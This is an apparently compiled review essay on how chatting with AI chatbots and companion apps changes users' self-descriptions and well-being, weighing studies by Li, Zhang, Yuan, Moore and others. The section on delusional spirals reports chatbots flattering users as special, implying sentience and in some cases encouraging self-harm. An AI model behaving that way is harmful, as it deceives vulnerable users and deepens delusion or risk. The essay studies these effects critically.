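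Li and colleagues randomly gave half the participants a list of personal topics, such as their most treasured memory or what they would do if time and money were no object. The other half got impersonal topics, such as why cats are popular on the internet. The chats had to last between five and 15 minutes, and averaged nine. Because most people use chatbots with their default manner, the researchers did not give the chatbot a personality and told it only to talk about the user's topic in short, natural sentences.

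To measure that default personality, they had GPT-4o rate itself on the same 20 traits 100 times and averaged the answers. They then calculated how far each participant's self-description was from the chatbot's:

distance = |s₁ − a₁| + |s₂ − a₂| + … + |s₂₀ − a₂₀|

Here s is the person's rating on a trait and a is the chatbot's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. The distance is 0 for identical profiles and 20 for completely opposite ones.

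For three of the traits, GPT-4o's averages were 0.79 for cheerful, 0.66 for outgoing and 0.09 for jealous. Suppose Nadia rates herself 0.50, 0.30 and 0.40 on these traits before the chat, and 0.55, 0.32 and 0.34 after it.

Before: 0.29 + 0.36 + 0.31 = 0.96

After: 0.24 + 0.34 + 0.25 = 0.83

Her distance has fallen by 0.13, and that fall is her degree of alignment.

Among participants who discussed personal topics, the average distance between their ratings and the chatbot's, summed over 20 traits, fell from 4.188 before the chat to 3.832 after it. Per trait, the distance fell by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale, from about 21 to about 19. Among those who discussed impersonal topics, the summed distance fell from 4.545 to 4.384, or 0.8 points per trait, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.279).

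That p-value includes a strict correction for making several comparisons. Without it, the value would be about 0.047, just under the usual threshold. The evidence for a larger shift on personal topics is therefore stronger than the evidence for no shift on impersonal ones. A direct test of the difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.026).

The change is also small compared with the ordinary variation in people's answers. Between the two questionnaires, participants' ratings moved by an average of 7.8 points per trait in either direction, while the net movement towards the chatbot over the whole sample was about 1.3 points.

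### What the personal topics changed

The experiment had no control group that filled in the questionnaire twice without a conversation, and none that talked to a human partner, so Izuma and Kakinuma's objection applies here too. GPT-4o's profile was a fixed average of 100 answers, but participants' own answers could still become steadier the second time, which would tend to bring them closer to any fixed profile.

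Li and colleagues reply that steadier answers cannot explain why the shift was larger on personal topics, because they would have had the same effect in both groups. This is a reasonable defence of the difference between the groups, which is about one point per trait. But someone who talks about her own life for nine minutes also has that time to think about what she is like, so her second set of answers may be more considered, and therefore less erratic, than those of someone who discussed cats.

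Both groups also talked to the same chatbot with the same personality, so the comparison shows that the topic of conversation matters, but not that the chatbot's personality does. Li and colleagues suggest that personal talk exposes people to more of the chatbot's personality, because impersonal talk is more objective. Another possibility is that some of the topics could lead people to describe themselves as less cranky, whoever was listening. Several asked people to recall an accomplishment that made them proud, the best gift they had received or what they were most grateful for.

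The chatbot could also have influenced people by describing them. Li and colleagues searched all 1,919 turns of conversation for the trait words in the questionnaire and found them in only 13, so GPT-4o probably didn't change people's answers by telling them they were generous or loyal. But the search would miss indirect compliments. If Nadia mentions that she drove all night to see her grandmother and the chatbot replies that her grandmother is lucky to have her, it has implied that Nadia is loyal without using the word.

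### Towards the chatbot or towards a better self

GPT-4o described itself favourably, with lower scores than the average participant's on all eight unflattering traits and higher scores on eight of the twelve flattering ones. A participant who simply described herself more kindly the second time would therefore usually have moved closer to the chatbot's scores.

Li and colleagues publish the average ratings for each trait, which allow a rough check of whether people were copying the chatbot or drifting towards a more flattering picture of themselves. GPT-4o rated itself lower than the participants rated themselves on four flattering traits, so copying should have lowered the participants' ratings on those traits, while a drift towards flattery should have raised them. The table shows these four traits and, for comparison, the four that changed most, on a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged across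 all 92 participants.

| Trait | GPT-4o | Participants before | Participants after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-tempered | 14.8 | 28.8 | 22.5 |
| Cranky | 13.3 | 32.3 | 26.1 |
| Stingy | 9.5 | 35.4 | 29.3 |
| Enthusiastic | 79.7 | 60.6 | 65.7 |
| Generous | 65.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| Organised | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Affectionate | 65.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| Loyal | 81.4 | 85.3 | 83.3 |

Self-ratings barely changed on the four traits that could distinguish copying the chatbot from flattering oneself. Ratings for generous and organised rose slightly, away from the chatbot, while those for affectionate and loyal fell towards it. Only the fall in loyal reached two points. Nearly all the change was on traits where copying and self-flattery would both shift ratings in the same direction.

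The traits that changed most also depend on mood. People feel less cranky and more enthusiastic after a pleasant chat, and some will describe themselves that way on a questionnaire that asks what they are like in general. Li and colleagues describe the shifts as short-term states rather than lasting changes.

They also report that participants saw the chatbot's personality accurately, since their average ratings of it correlated at 0.954 with its ratings of itself. But any likeable character would score high on the twelve flattering traits and low on the eight unflattering ones. Calculated from the published averages, participants' self-descriptions before the chat correlated with GPT-4o's profile at about 0.93. The profile is a more flattering version of how an ordinary person describes herself, so it is hard to tell whether participants moved towards it or towards what most people say.

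Welker and colleagues found something similar when people talked to each other. After one conversation, participants had moved closer to the typical self-view of their group, which the comparison group had not reliably done. Welker suggests that conversation may help keep people aligned with their social networks. In Li and colleagues' study, however, the average itself shifted, especially on the unflattering traits. Gathering around the average would have left it roughly unchanged, so something also moved many participants in the same direction.

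Experiments could address this problem by varying the chatbot's personality. Li and colleagues used only GPT-4o's default and recommend testing others. An anxious chatbot like the one in Castiello and colleagues' experiments would be a good choice, because few people want to be more anxious. If people who talked to it rated themselves as more anxious than people who talked to a calm one, neither flattery nor a better mood could explain the result. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own that comes closer to this test. People's confidence in their decisions moved towards the confidence an AI expressed, even when they only saw the AI's confidence and did not work with it. Confidence in a particular decision is probably easier to influence than a belief about one's own character.

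### Length, enjoyment and awareness

Longer conversations were associated with more alignment (r = 0.245, so length accounts for about 6 percent of the variation). Participants could stop whenever they liked after the first five minutes, and those who kept going may have been enjoying themselves or already warming to the chatbot. Li and colleagues do not claim that the extra time caused the extra alignment. An experiment could test this by stopping some chats at five minutes and others at fifteen.

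Participants who aligned more with the chatbot also tended to enjoy the chat more. If one participant's self-description moved about 2.5 points per trait closer to the chatbot than another's, that participant would be expected to enjoy the chat about half a point more on a seven-point scale. Li and colleagues argue that people who become more like the chatbot judge its personality more accurately, which gives them a stronger sense of sharing its thoughts and feelings and so makes the chat more enjoyable.

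The accuracy step played a minor role in the study's own estimates. The total effect of alignment on enjoyment was 0.951, of which 0.259 went through the full chain and 0.683 went through the sense of sharing thoughts and feelings without involving accuracy. Participants also rated the chatbot's personality after rating their own on the same scale, so those who assumed it was like them would look accurate if their self-ratings were close to its personality. A good mood alone could also have produced much of the pattern, since it would improve both people's descriptions of themselves and their opinion of the chat.

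At the end, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any change in how they saw themselves. Of the 46 who had discussed personal topics, 33 (72 percent) said no. Li and colleagues conclude that most were unaware of the alignment. That may be so, but participants may also have been right that nothing important had changed. Few people would notice a shift of 1.8 points on a slider, and those whose answers hadn't moved at all would also have said no. It would be more useful to know whether the 13 who noticed a change had moved further than the others.

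### Becoming more like one another

If everyone moves towards the same chatbot, they should also move towards each other. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing all 1,035 pairs of the 46 participants in the personal group. The average distance between two people fell from 5.319 to 5.065 (about 1.3 points per trait).

The researchers report this fall as highly significant (t = −10.0), but the test treats the 1,035 pairs as independent, even though each person belongs to 45 of them. If one unusual participant gives more moderate answers the second time, 45 distances can shrink at once. The same size of effect in 46 independent measurements would give a t of about 2.1, near the threshold for significance. Resampling people instead of pairs would give a more trustworthy figure. The test also left out the impersonal group, so it cannot show how much of the fall came from answering the questionnaire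 twice.

Li and colleagues worry about this result because millions of people talk to the same few AI models, whereas friends influence one another in small and varied groups. If these conversations had lasting effects, people from different cultures might come to describe themselves in more similar terms. The experiment measured people only once, minutes after a single chat, so the researchers call for long-term studies.

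### Chatting compared with keeping a journal

Journaling is a useful comparison for talking to a chatbot because people who write in a diary think about themselves without meeting another personality. Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 52 university students in Singapore in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*. Each student spent five evenings talking for at least five minutes to a version of ChatGPT that a standard prompt had made friendly, and another five evenings writing a journal. About half chatted first and the rest journaled first, with a two-day break in between.

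The students rated technology as much more empathetic after the week of chats than after the week of journaling (68 vs. 52 out of 100). They also rated it as somewhat more alive, but not reliably more human-like. Their self-esteem was lower after the chats than after journaling (2.63 vs. 2.72 on a four-point scale; d = −0.29, p = 0.045).

This evidence is weak. Ho and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor of 1.06, which means the data fit a real difference and no difference about equally well. Self-esteem was one of ten exploratory measures of well-being, and none of the other nine showed a significant difference. With ten independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant difference is about 40 percent. The chance would be somewhat lower here because measures such as loneliness and mood overlap, but still considerable.

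Even if the difference is real, the chats may not have lowered anyone's self-esteem. The researchers did not measure self-esteem at the start, so journaling may have raised it while the chats left it unchanged. Ho and colleagues suggest that replying to a chatbot takes the place of the reflection that makes journaling helpful, and that relying on a chatbot for approval could weaken people's sense of independence. The experiment did not test either idea.

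Li and colleagues' participants described themselves more favourably after a chat. This looks like the opposite result, but both could hold if chatting makes people feel a little better about themselves and journaling makes them feel better still. Self-esteem is also an overall judgment of one's worth, so Nadia could decide that she is less cranky than she thought without valuing herself any more. An experiment could test this directly by giving people Li and colleagues' personal topics and having some discuss them with a chatbot while others write about them alone.

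### Future selves and copies of the user

Some researchers design agents to change how people describe themselves, whereas with an ordinary chatbot any such change is a side effect. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Hayeon Jeon and others in which a language model played the user's future self, to see how this influenced people's beliefs about who they would become. They also cite work by Qingxiao Zheng and others, who made AI clones of people to help them see themselves more positively as presenters.

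A persona such as Juno tells Nadia something about Juno, but agents like these make predictions about the user. If an agent introduces itself as Nadia at forty and is confident, it is predicting that she will be confident too, which she can believe or reject. Because the prediction is about her future self, she could grow more hopeful about the future while still calling herself shy today. To test whether the label matters, researchers could give two groups the same confident persona and tell only one group that it was their future self.

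*Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) compared two versions of a "self-clone" chatbot, a copy of the user's present self designed for mental health support, with a baseline. Participants were more motivated and more accepting with both clones, and one reported having sometimes been more honest with the clone than with a therapist. These findings concern engagement, but they bear on self-description because Li and colleagues found the larger shift in candid conversation about oneself. Yet a perfect copy could produce no alignment as Li and colleagues define it, because the distance between the user and the agent would already be zero.

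A clone can therefore move someone's self-description towards its own traits only where the two differ. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026), a framework for designing such chatbots, proposes creating these differences deliberately. Its clones can reproduce part of a user's self-concept, alter it or contrast with it. A designer might make a clone less angry or more confident than the user, so that she could see how that version of herself would talk about the same problem.

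*Rewriting the Self* (2026) studied an AI that rewrote people's personal stories to help them see a difficult experience more constructively. When the new version was close to users' own outlook, they saw the AI as a mirror and found it affirming. When it was far from their outlook, they saw the AI as an outsider and often dismissed its advice. In between, they could experience it as "another self". This suggests that an agent changes people's self-descriptions most when it is somewhat different from them, and least when it is identical to them or very different.

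Li and colleagues found no sign of such a pattern. How much participants differed from GPT-4o at the start did not reliably predict how far they moved towards it. But GPT-4o, a polite chatbot with conventional virtues, probably did not seem alien to anyone, so the experiment was unlikely to find the point at which people start to resist.

Copies also reproduce only part of a person. Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* that a copy of someone's grandfather trained on his talks with his grandchild would differ from one trained on his talks with his drinking companions. A copy of Nadia trained on her messages to Juno would reflect how she writes late in the evening, when she is most open, to someone who never interrupts. If she took it as accurate, she could come to see herself as more talkative than she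 is in her seminar group.

In a philosophical paper mainly about AI copies of the dead, Voinea and colleagues argue that relationships help form a person's values, concerns and interests, and that relationships with copies could do so too. A copy might help a grieving person keep commitments she shared with the person who died, or it might keep her from adjusting to life without that person. These changes would be deeper than any the experiments have measured. For example, a person could keep rating her generosity at 70 while what she was generous towards changed completely.

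### When the agent moves too

In conversations between people, the link between alignment and enjoyment depended on both partners changing. Li and colleagues measured GPT-4o's personality outside the conversations and treated it as fixed, so any change in the distance between a participant and the model reflects only change in the participant.

Chatbots' self-descriptions can also change during a conversation. *Chameleon LLMs* (Xing, Niu and Srivastava, 2025) simulated long conversations between chatbots and users with set personas, and tested the chatbots' personalities before and after. Across several models, agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness shifted readily in response to the user, while emotional stability and intellect changed less. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows how much a model adapts but not how a person would respond to the change.

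If GPT-4o adapted to Li and colleagues' participants in the same way, each of them met a slightly different character, which by the end was probably more like the participant than its fixed profile was. Someone who told it quietly about a lost friend may have had a quieter companion than someone who described a holiday. Measuring the AI's traits after the conversation too, as Li and colleagues recommend, would show how much of any new resemblance came from the chatbot adapting to the person and how much from the person changing her view of herself.

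The answer also affects their worry about people becoming alike. A chatbot with one fixed personality would draw all its users towards the same point, while one that adapts to each user would draw them towards something closer to themselves, so users should converge less. If Xing and colleagues' pattern holds with real people, users of the same model should grow alike mainly in how calm they say they are, since the model adapts least on that trait. Two traits of this kind, cranky and hot-tempered, were among those that changed most in Li and colleagues' data. But a pleasant ten-minute conversation would also improve how people rate themselves on these traits, so a test of the prediction should have them describe themselves again some days later, after the mood has passed.

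## What users of companion apps do and report

The experiments lasted minutes or days, and the researchers usually decided what the chatbot was like. Companion app users choose or write their own characters, and many talk to them for months. Researchers have studied these users through forum posts, surveys, donated conversations and interviews. None of the studies included an identification questionnaire. Researchers instead measured companionship, attachment or well-being, or categorized what people wrote, so the findings can suggest that users identify with their characters but cannot establish it.

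### Performing and directing on Character.AI

On Character.AI, users talk to characters that they or other users have written, many of them based on games, films and books. Users can also write a profile for the character they play. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, analysed 22,374 posts from the service's forum on Reddit between October 2022 and March 2025. They started from identity negotiation theory, which holds that people establish who they are by communicating with others and feel secure when others endorse that identity. Three researchers coded a sample of posts by hand and wrote a codebook, which they then applied to the whole set with a language model, GPT-4o-mini.

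The table gives the themes they found, with the number of posts for each. A post could count towards several themes.

| | Theme | Posts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motives | Social fulfilment | 2,997 | Having a pirate husband, two vampire husbands and a Viking one |
| | Emotional regulation | 2,387 | Working through trauma alongside therapy |
| | Immersive fanwork | 1,701 | Insisting on Poseidon as he is in one particular game |
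| | Creative work | 1,696 | Practising dialogue for fan fiction |
| | Violence play | 1,254 | Overpowering a menacing character by magic |
| Expectations | The character follows the conversation | 5,166 | Summarising the plot every four messages so that it remembers |
| | The character respects boundaries | 2,355 | Keeping a story free of sexual content |
| | The character plays its part as trained | 1,441 | Supplying sample dialogue |
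| Identity strategies | Dealing with a character others have shaped | 2,347 | Rejecting a version that reflects its creator's opinions |
| | Correcting the character | 1,619 | Reminding it that it is shorter than the user |
| | Playing a persona | 1,166 | Being a dragon one day and a ghost the next |
| | Responding to how the character refers to the user | 693 | Editing every reply that gets the user's gender wrong |
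| Emotional outcomes | Attachment | 4,432 | Sobbing after a creator deleted a favourite character |
| | Embarrassment | 552 | Using a false name in case a friend sees the chats |
| | Remembering the dead | 235 | Making a chatbot of a late girlfriend |

The attachment figure is probably too high. In a test on 400 posts, the researchers found an emotional outcome in 33 and the model found one in 74.

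Ma and colleagues conclude that users are both performers and directors. As directors, they write the character's profile, edit its replies, and ask for new ones until they get something they like. This does not always work. One user specified that a character was the shorter of the two, but the chatbot still described it as "towering" over the user, presumably because romantic heroes are often written that way. Users mostly corrected the character rather than adapting to it, which Ma and colleagues see as the main difference from two people negotiating who they are. A character may therefore resemble its user because the user edited it to.

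As performers, some users play themselves in the scene, which the forum calls a "self-insert". One described a persona that looked just like them but could conjure hot dogs at will. Others play someone they would like to be. A user who had first presented as a girl took a male persona and was happy to "get to be the man I want to be". Another, already questioning their gender, tried he/him pronouns with the chatbots to see how it felt and realised they were trans.

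The last two cases come closest to ideal-self play of any in the posts, though "ideal" may be the wrong word. A trans man who plays a man may feel that he is showing his actual self for once, where nobody he knows can see it. Both users seem to have learned something about themselves from the role that stayed with them after the scene. The theory of merging with a character does not require such a lasting effect. People can also play a role without merging with the character, as with a lesbian user who said she sometimes has romances with male characters "because I'm not my character and it's fun".

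The posts that Ma and colleagues quote mostly describe wanting a character, correcting it or missing it. They rarely describe seeing events from the character's side, as Cohen's definition requires. The character's comments about the user matter more. One user was pleased that the chatbots called her curves beautiful after she gained weight. Another set up a scene with a cheating partner who was trying to make amends, and the chatbot told the user that they "just weren't enough for me". Even though they had set up the scene themselves, the user started crying and put it down to problems with self-esteem.

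The study collected the forum's top-ranking posts, and people who write popular posts about a chatbot are unlikely to be typical users. Funny or harrowing stories also rank higher than accounts of ordinary chats. The results therefore reflect what people discussed on the forum, which may differ from what most users do.

### Companionship use and well-being

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 adults in the United States who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters. About half had used it for over a year. Of the participants, 237 also donated their conversations, a total of 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026.

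When participants had to pick one main purpose for using chatbots, only 11.8 percent chose the social option. But 51 percent described the relationship with words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner", and 92.9 percent of those who donated conversations had at least one that the researchers' models classed as companionship.

The 51 percent figure is partly due to the survey's wording. According to the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), the journal version, the survey asked people to describe the relationship in a few keywords and gave "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples. "Friend" and "partner" count as companionship, and people in a hurry tend to copy examples.

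The conversations are also hard to classify because so many were role-play. Romantic role-play appeared in 68 percent of the donated sessions, and someone who writes a love scene for two characters may not be seeking love from the chatbot. In one session, the user and the chatbot played a prince and a goblin girl who had swapped bodies. A plot like this strongly encourages users to take another's perspective, but the researchers recorded the topics of the chats, not whether users shared a character's feelings.

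Participants who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being on a six-question measure of life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. The difference in the main model was −0.48 (95 percent confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25), about the same as the difference between single people and people with partners (−0.47). Well-being was also lower when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions or from their chats.

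Zhang and colleagues report that the gap was wider among people who used chatbots more intensively. It is easy to misread this as saying that companionship users feel worse the more they chat. The model's two coefficients give a different picture:

- people with other main purposes: well-being rises by 0.30 for each step up the intensity scale
- companionship users: 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01, which is flat

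The gap widened because heavy users with other purposes reported higher well-being. That may be partly because the intensity scale includes the statement "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots", which people who are content with life may find easier to say. By contrast, companionship users who were more willing to disclose personal matters reported lower well-being (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30 per step), while willingness to disclose made little difference among other users.

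The study cannot show that companionship use lowers well-being, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They surveyed everyone only once, and unhappy people may turn to chatbots for company and tell them more. An illness or a bereavement could also cause both the unhappiness and the chatting. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and when the researchers accounted for the size of people's networks, in a model without intensity, the gap was only −0.22. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), a news article about the research, states that users with few offline contacts felt lonelier after seeking support from chatbots, but a single survey cannot show which came first.

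Having few close contacts was linked to lower well-being to about the same degree whether or not people used chatbots for companionship, so there was no sign that chatbots made up for a lack of friends.

Studies that follow people over time can help show whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or the reverse. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* reports on one such study, which found initial evidence that lonely people may turn to chatbots for company and that this may then deepen their loneliness. The analyses were exploratory, and in one of them, more chatbot use did not lead to lower social connection later.

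### Before and after a first post about Replika

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared what Replika users wrote on Reddit before and after they first contributed to a Replika forum. The study identified 3,451 users by the phrases "my Replika" and "my Rep", and collected everything they had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after that contribution. For comparison, it did the same with people who posted in forums about ChatGPT and similar chatbots or about voice assistants, and with people who had not posted about AI at all.

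Researchers matched Replika users to comparison users with similar habits, vocabulary and signs of distress in the first year. They then subtracted the change in the comparison group from the change among Replika users. For example, if lonely-sounding posts rose from two to four in a hundred among Replika users and from two to three among their matches, the estimated effect would be one extra post in a hundred.

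After that first contribution, Replika users' posts contained more language associated with loneliness, depression, stress and suicidal thoughts than the posts of both groups. They also contained more words about other people, which earlier research has linked to better psychological outcomes. The share of a person's posts with language associated with loneliness rose by an estimated half a percentage point or so. This is a large relative increase because people seldom write such posts. A separate matched comparison put the difference at 106 percent against users of other AI and 63 percent against people who had not posted about AI.

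This matched comparison is better evidence about cause than a single survey, but it assumes that the matched people would otherwise have gone on in the same way. If someone went through a breakup the week before downloading Replika, that assumption would fail, and a year of earlier posts would not reveal it. The study also uses a person's first post in a Replika forum as the starting point, which may be long after they began using the app. People explaining there why they wanted a companion are likely to write about being lonely. If the researchers counted those posts, the loneliness score could rise without anybody feeling lonelier.

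In Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, stresses that the effects depend heavily on context. None of the measured outcomes covered how people saw themselves, so the researchers had to ask them.

### What users say about their sense of self

Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 people in the United States who used companion apps. One had told Replika about several bad decisions, and it advised taking more time when deciding. "I didn't actually know this about myself," the participant said of their habit of rushing. Another said that talking to a chatbot had made them more confident and more positive about life.

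In the first case, a chatbot's remark became part of a user's self-description, and the user did not need to resemble the chatbot or want to be like it. Users sometimes look for a character that resembles someone other than themselves. One participant, who had lost a girlfriend, chose a celebrity character on Character.AI because it had her positive way of thinking. Another rehearsed an awkward conversation with a friend by talking to a fictional character chosen for its resemblance to that friend. A questionnaire that asks only whether the agent is "like me" would not capture either kind of resemblance.

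*Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten people in China who had used the same companion app for at least six months. One said that after many conversations, "I become clearer about what I care about". Others became less sure of their own judgment when they relied on the companion's suggestions. One practised jokes with the app and grew bolder with colleagues, while another retreated to it during arguments "because it never argues back".

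The researchers then surveyed 612 users and measured their self-concept clarity, which is how definite and stable people's beliefs about themselves are. This is the only one of these studies to measure the self-concept with a scale. Users who were more attached reported greater clarity (β = 0.51), higher well-being and less loneliness, and those with greater clarity reported more social life offline.

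This does not necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues, because the two surveys asked different things. Liu and colleagues' attachment questions include whether users would be sad if the service stopped or upset at missing a day. Zhang and colleagues put similar statements in their intensity scale, and higher scores on that scale also went with higher well-being. People in their survey whose main purpose was companionship reported lower well-being, but Liu and colleagues did not compare purposes.

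There are also reasons to doubt the Chinese data. The survey required six months of continuous use, yet 38.6 percent of respondents reported three months or less. A quarter said they had a PhD and nearly a quarter were over 65, which is odd for users of companion apps. The paper quotes a participant 11, although it lists only ten interviewees. Respondents also answered only once, so the survey can't establish cause and effect, and people with a clear sense of who they are may simply form attachments more easily.

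A general-purpose chatbot can raise similar questions. *Encountering Generative AI* (2025) draws on interviews with 16 young adults in Norway about ChatGPT and treats the self as a story that a person tells and has the authority to interpret. ChatGPT helped participants make sense of their lives, but the help could be superficial, and they risked handing over some of the deliberation. Comparing lists of traits from before and after a chat would not detect these effects on how people form a view of themselves.

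### Delusional spirals

In 2025, news outlets began to report on people who had developed false beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. Researchers often call these episodes delusional spirals. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, interviewed nine people from an online community for people who had been through such a spiral.

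The interviewees described a change in how they saw themselves. One said the chatbot had been "planting seeds of grandiosity, uniqueness, and how I'm special". Some came to see themselves as saviours with a mission. They had worked with the chatbot on physics, cryptography or metaphysics, and one thought it played on a wish for discovery, visibility and validation. Many rejected their families' concerns. Afterwards, people described that time with words such as "stupid" and "I was just wrong", although one planned to keep using chatbots for work.

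People may misremember such an episode, particularly once they have decided that it was a mistake. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) instead analyzes 391,562 chat messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. A language model checked each message for 28 features, such as a claim by the chatbot to be sentient. The model agreed with the researchers' majority judgment on 78 percent of a test sample. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, accounted for 81 percent of the chats, so these users were mostly not on companion apps.

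The chatbot attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent of its messages, and implied that it was sentient in 21.2 percent. One user tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite the religions.

Users also worked to preserve the chatbot's identity. Some wrote elaborate messages to carry "their" chatbot's personality into a new conversation, then tested whether it was still the same one. One user asked the chatbot for such a message, pasted it into many conversations and kept revising it, until the chatbot wrote that the user had built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding". Character.AI users do much the same work when they write a profile and correct the replies, but they seem to interpret the result differently. Those who see themselves as directing a character complain when it departs from its script, whereas this user's chatbot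 presented the script as a discovery.

These users did not identify with the chatbot in Cohen's sense, which would mean adopting its viewpoint and losing sight of themselves. If anything, they became more preoccupied with themselves, because the chatbot kept writing about how important they were. No one measured whether the chatbot resembled them. If there is a link with the self-concept, it comes more from flattery and shared authorship than from likeness.

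In the chat logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Theories of feedback between user and chatbot would predict this, but romantic messages cluster in certain conversations, so either party's declaration will tend to have others near it, whoever started. Conversations also tended to continue longer after romantic messages, though Moore and colleagues say that such topics could either promote heavy use or result from it. Their paper gives inconsistent counts of users who expressed romantic interest, with all 19 in one passage and 15 in another.

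When users in these exchanges expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 percent of cases, and it encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10 percent. One of the users died by suicide.

The logs don't measure how common such spirals are, because the participants volunteered after being harmed. Many came from a support group, and some had already appeared in the news. The researchers also left out logs without signs of delusion, so every remaining user showed them. People who had similar conversations and came to no harm had no reason to come forward. Without them, nobody can tell whether a chatbot that calls its user a genius makes delusions more likely, or whether long, intimate chats usually contain such praise. Checking equally long conversations by ordinary users for the same 28 features would help, but it would not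 establish how vulnerable each person was beforehand.

*DelusionEval* (2026) examines the chatbot's part more directly. It splits transcripts from 18 people who reported spirals into 677 conversation histories and tests how current chatbots respond to them. The chatbots still showed behaviours typical of spirals. Because the user's messages are fixed, the test cannot show whether a more sceptical reply would have changed what the person came to believe.

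## Whether a similar agent protects or destabilises vulnerable users

The people in the delusional-spiral studies were harmed while using chatbots that praised and agreed with them, but nobody measured whether those chatbots resembled them. A chatbot presented as having the same troubles as its user might have helped or made things worse.

Suppose that one winter Nadia is sleeping badly, has stopped going to seminars and is convinced that the other students think she is stupid. Juno writes that she once hid in her room for most of a term too.

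### Two chains from one message

In the protective chain, Nadia feels understood, so she tells Juno things she has kept from her sister. Juno isn't shocked, and Nadia becomes less ashamed. Juno then describes finally emailing her own tutor, and Nadia follows the example of someone like herself and emails hers.

In the destabilising chain, Nadia expects Juno to be on her side, and Juno agrees that the other students look down on her. They spend the evening talking about how bad things are. Because Juno always responds with understanding, Nadia stops asking her sister what she thinks and never hears a different account of the seminar. By spring she depends on Juno to tell her what she is like, but Juno's answers follow whatever she last typed, so she becomes less sure of who she is.

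Both chains begin with Nadia feeling understood and talking more, so closeness ratings and hours on the app would look the same in either case. The table lists observations that would differ.

| Step | If likeness protects | If likeness destabilises | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood | She still feels understood when Juno questions her | The feeling depends on Juno agreeing | Have Juno doubt one of her interpretations, then ask her |
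| Disclosure | She later tells a person too | Only Juno knows | Ask a month later who else knows |
| Mood | Shame is lower the next day | Relief fades overnight and the low mood returns | Ask the next morning as well as after the chat |
| Coping and correction | She tries what Juno tried | She consults fewer people | Count what she attempts and whom she asks |
| Self-concept | Her view of herself is steadier, and friends recognise it | It is less definite, or definite and unrecognisable to friends | Repeat a clarity questionnaire and ask a friend to describe her |

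The last row needs the friend because the destabilising chain is inconsistent. Agreement should make people more certain, yet the chain ends with someone less certain of who she is. Nadia could be surer about the other students and less sure about herself. But some people in delusional spirals became very sure of themselves, as saviours with a mission, and a questionnaire on self-concept clarity might record that certainty as an improvement.

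### Films about a character in crisis

In *Who Identifies with Suicidal Film Characters?* (2013), Till, Herberth and colleagues showed 60 adults one of two dramas in which the protagonist dies by suicide. Viewers who shared his sex, age or level of education did not identify with him more. More empathetic viewers identified with him more in one film (r = 0.55) but not in the other (r = 0.03). With about 30 viewers per film, the experiment could detect only strong links. The researchers suggest that having a similar problem might matter more than being the same age.

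In Till and Niederkrotenthaler's *Suicide in Films*, 154 people who were not suicidal watched a film about suicide, a censored version of one, or a drama without suicide. Identifying more with the protagonist appeared to make the negative effects stronger. Viewers in general were sadder and tenser afterwards, but they also reported higher self-esteem, more satisfaction with life and less suicidal thinking. The kind of film made no relevant difference. A lower mood after an hour with an unhappy character may therefore be an ordinary response to drama rather than a sign of danger.

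Niederkrotenthaler and Till (2019), in *Effects of suicide awareness materials on individuals with recent suicidal ideation*, write that harm from portrayals of suicide seems most pronounced among vulnerable people who identify strongly with the person who died. They cite an experiment comparing films in which the protagonist died by suicide, died of natural causes or recovered. Viewers who began with more suicidal thoughts identified more with the protagonist who died by suicide (r = 0.44). Their suicidal thoughts then increased, particularly if they identified strongly. Initial suicidal thoughts were unrelated to how strongly viewers identified with the other two protagonists.

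Only 31 people watched the film that ended in suicide, and the researchers excluded anyone with a high score at the start, but the result still supports part of the destabilising chain. The viewers shared the character's despair, and a film cannot adapt to agree with its viewers, so a shared low mood may do harm without flattery.

### Someone who came through it

Niederkrotenthaler and Till tested whether reading about a similar person protects vulnerable readers. Their 266 participants were adults who had thought about or attempted suicide in the past year, a group that earlier trials had left out. Each read one of three articles. In one, a woman called Martina describes her own crisis and how a counsellor on a telephone crisis line helped her. In another, a prevention expert gives advice and tells an equivalent story about a patient. In the control article, Martina campaigns to rebuild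 a railway line.

People who read Martina's own story had lower suicide risk scores than the control group, both immediately and a week later. The effect was small (d = −0.18), and more than half of the participants did not return for the second measurement. The effect was reportedly stronger among people who had attempted suicide, but the trial included only 51 of them. If they dropped out at the same rate as the others, about eight remained in each group.

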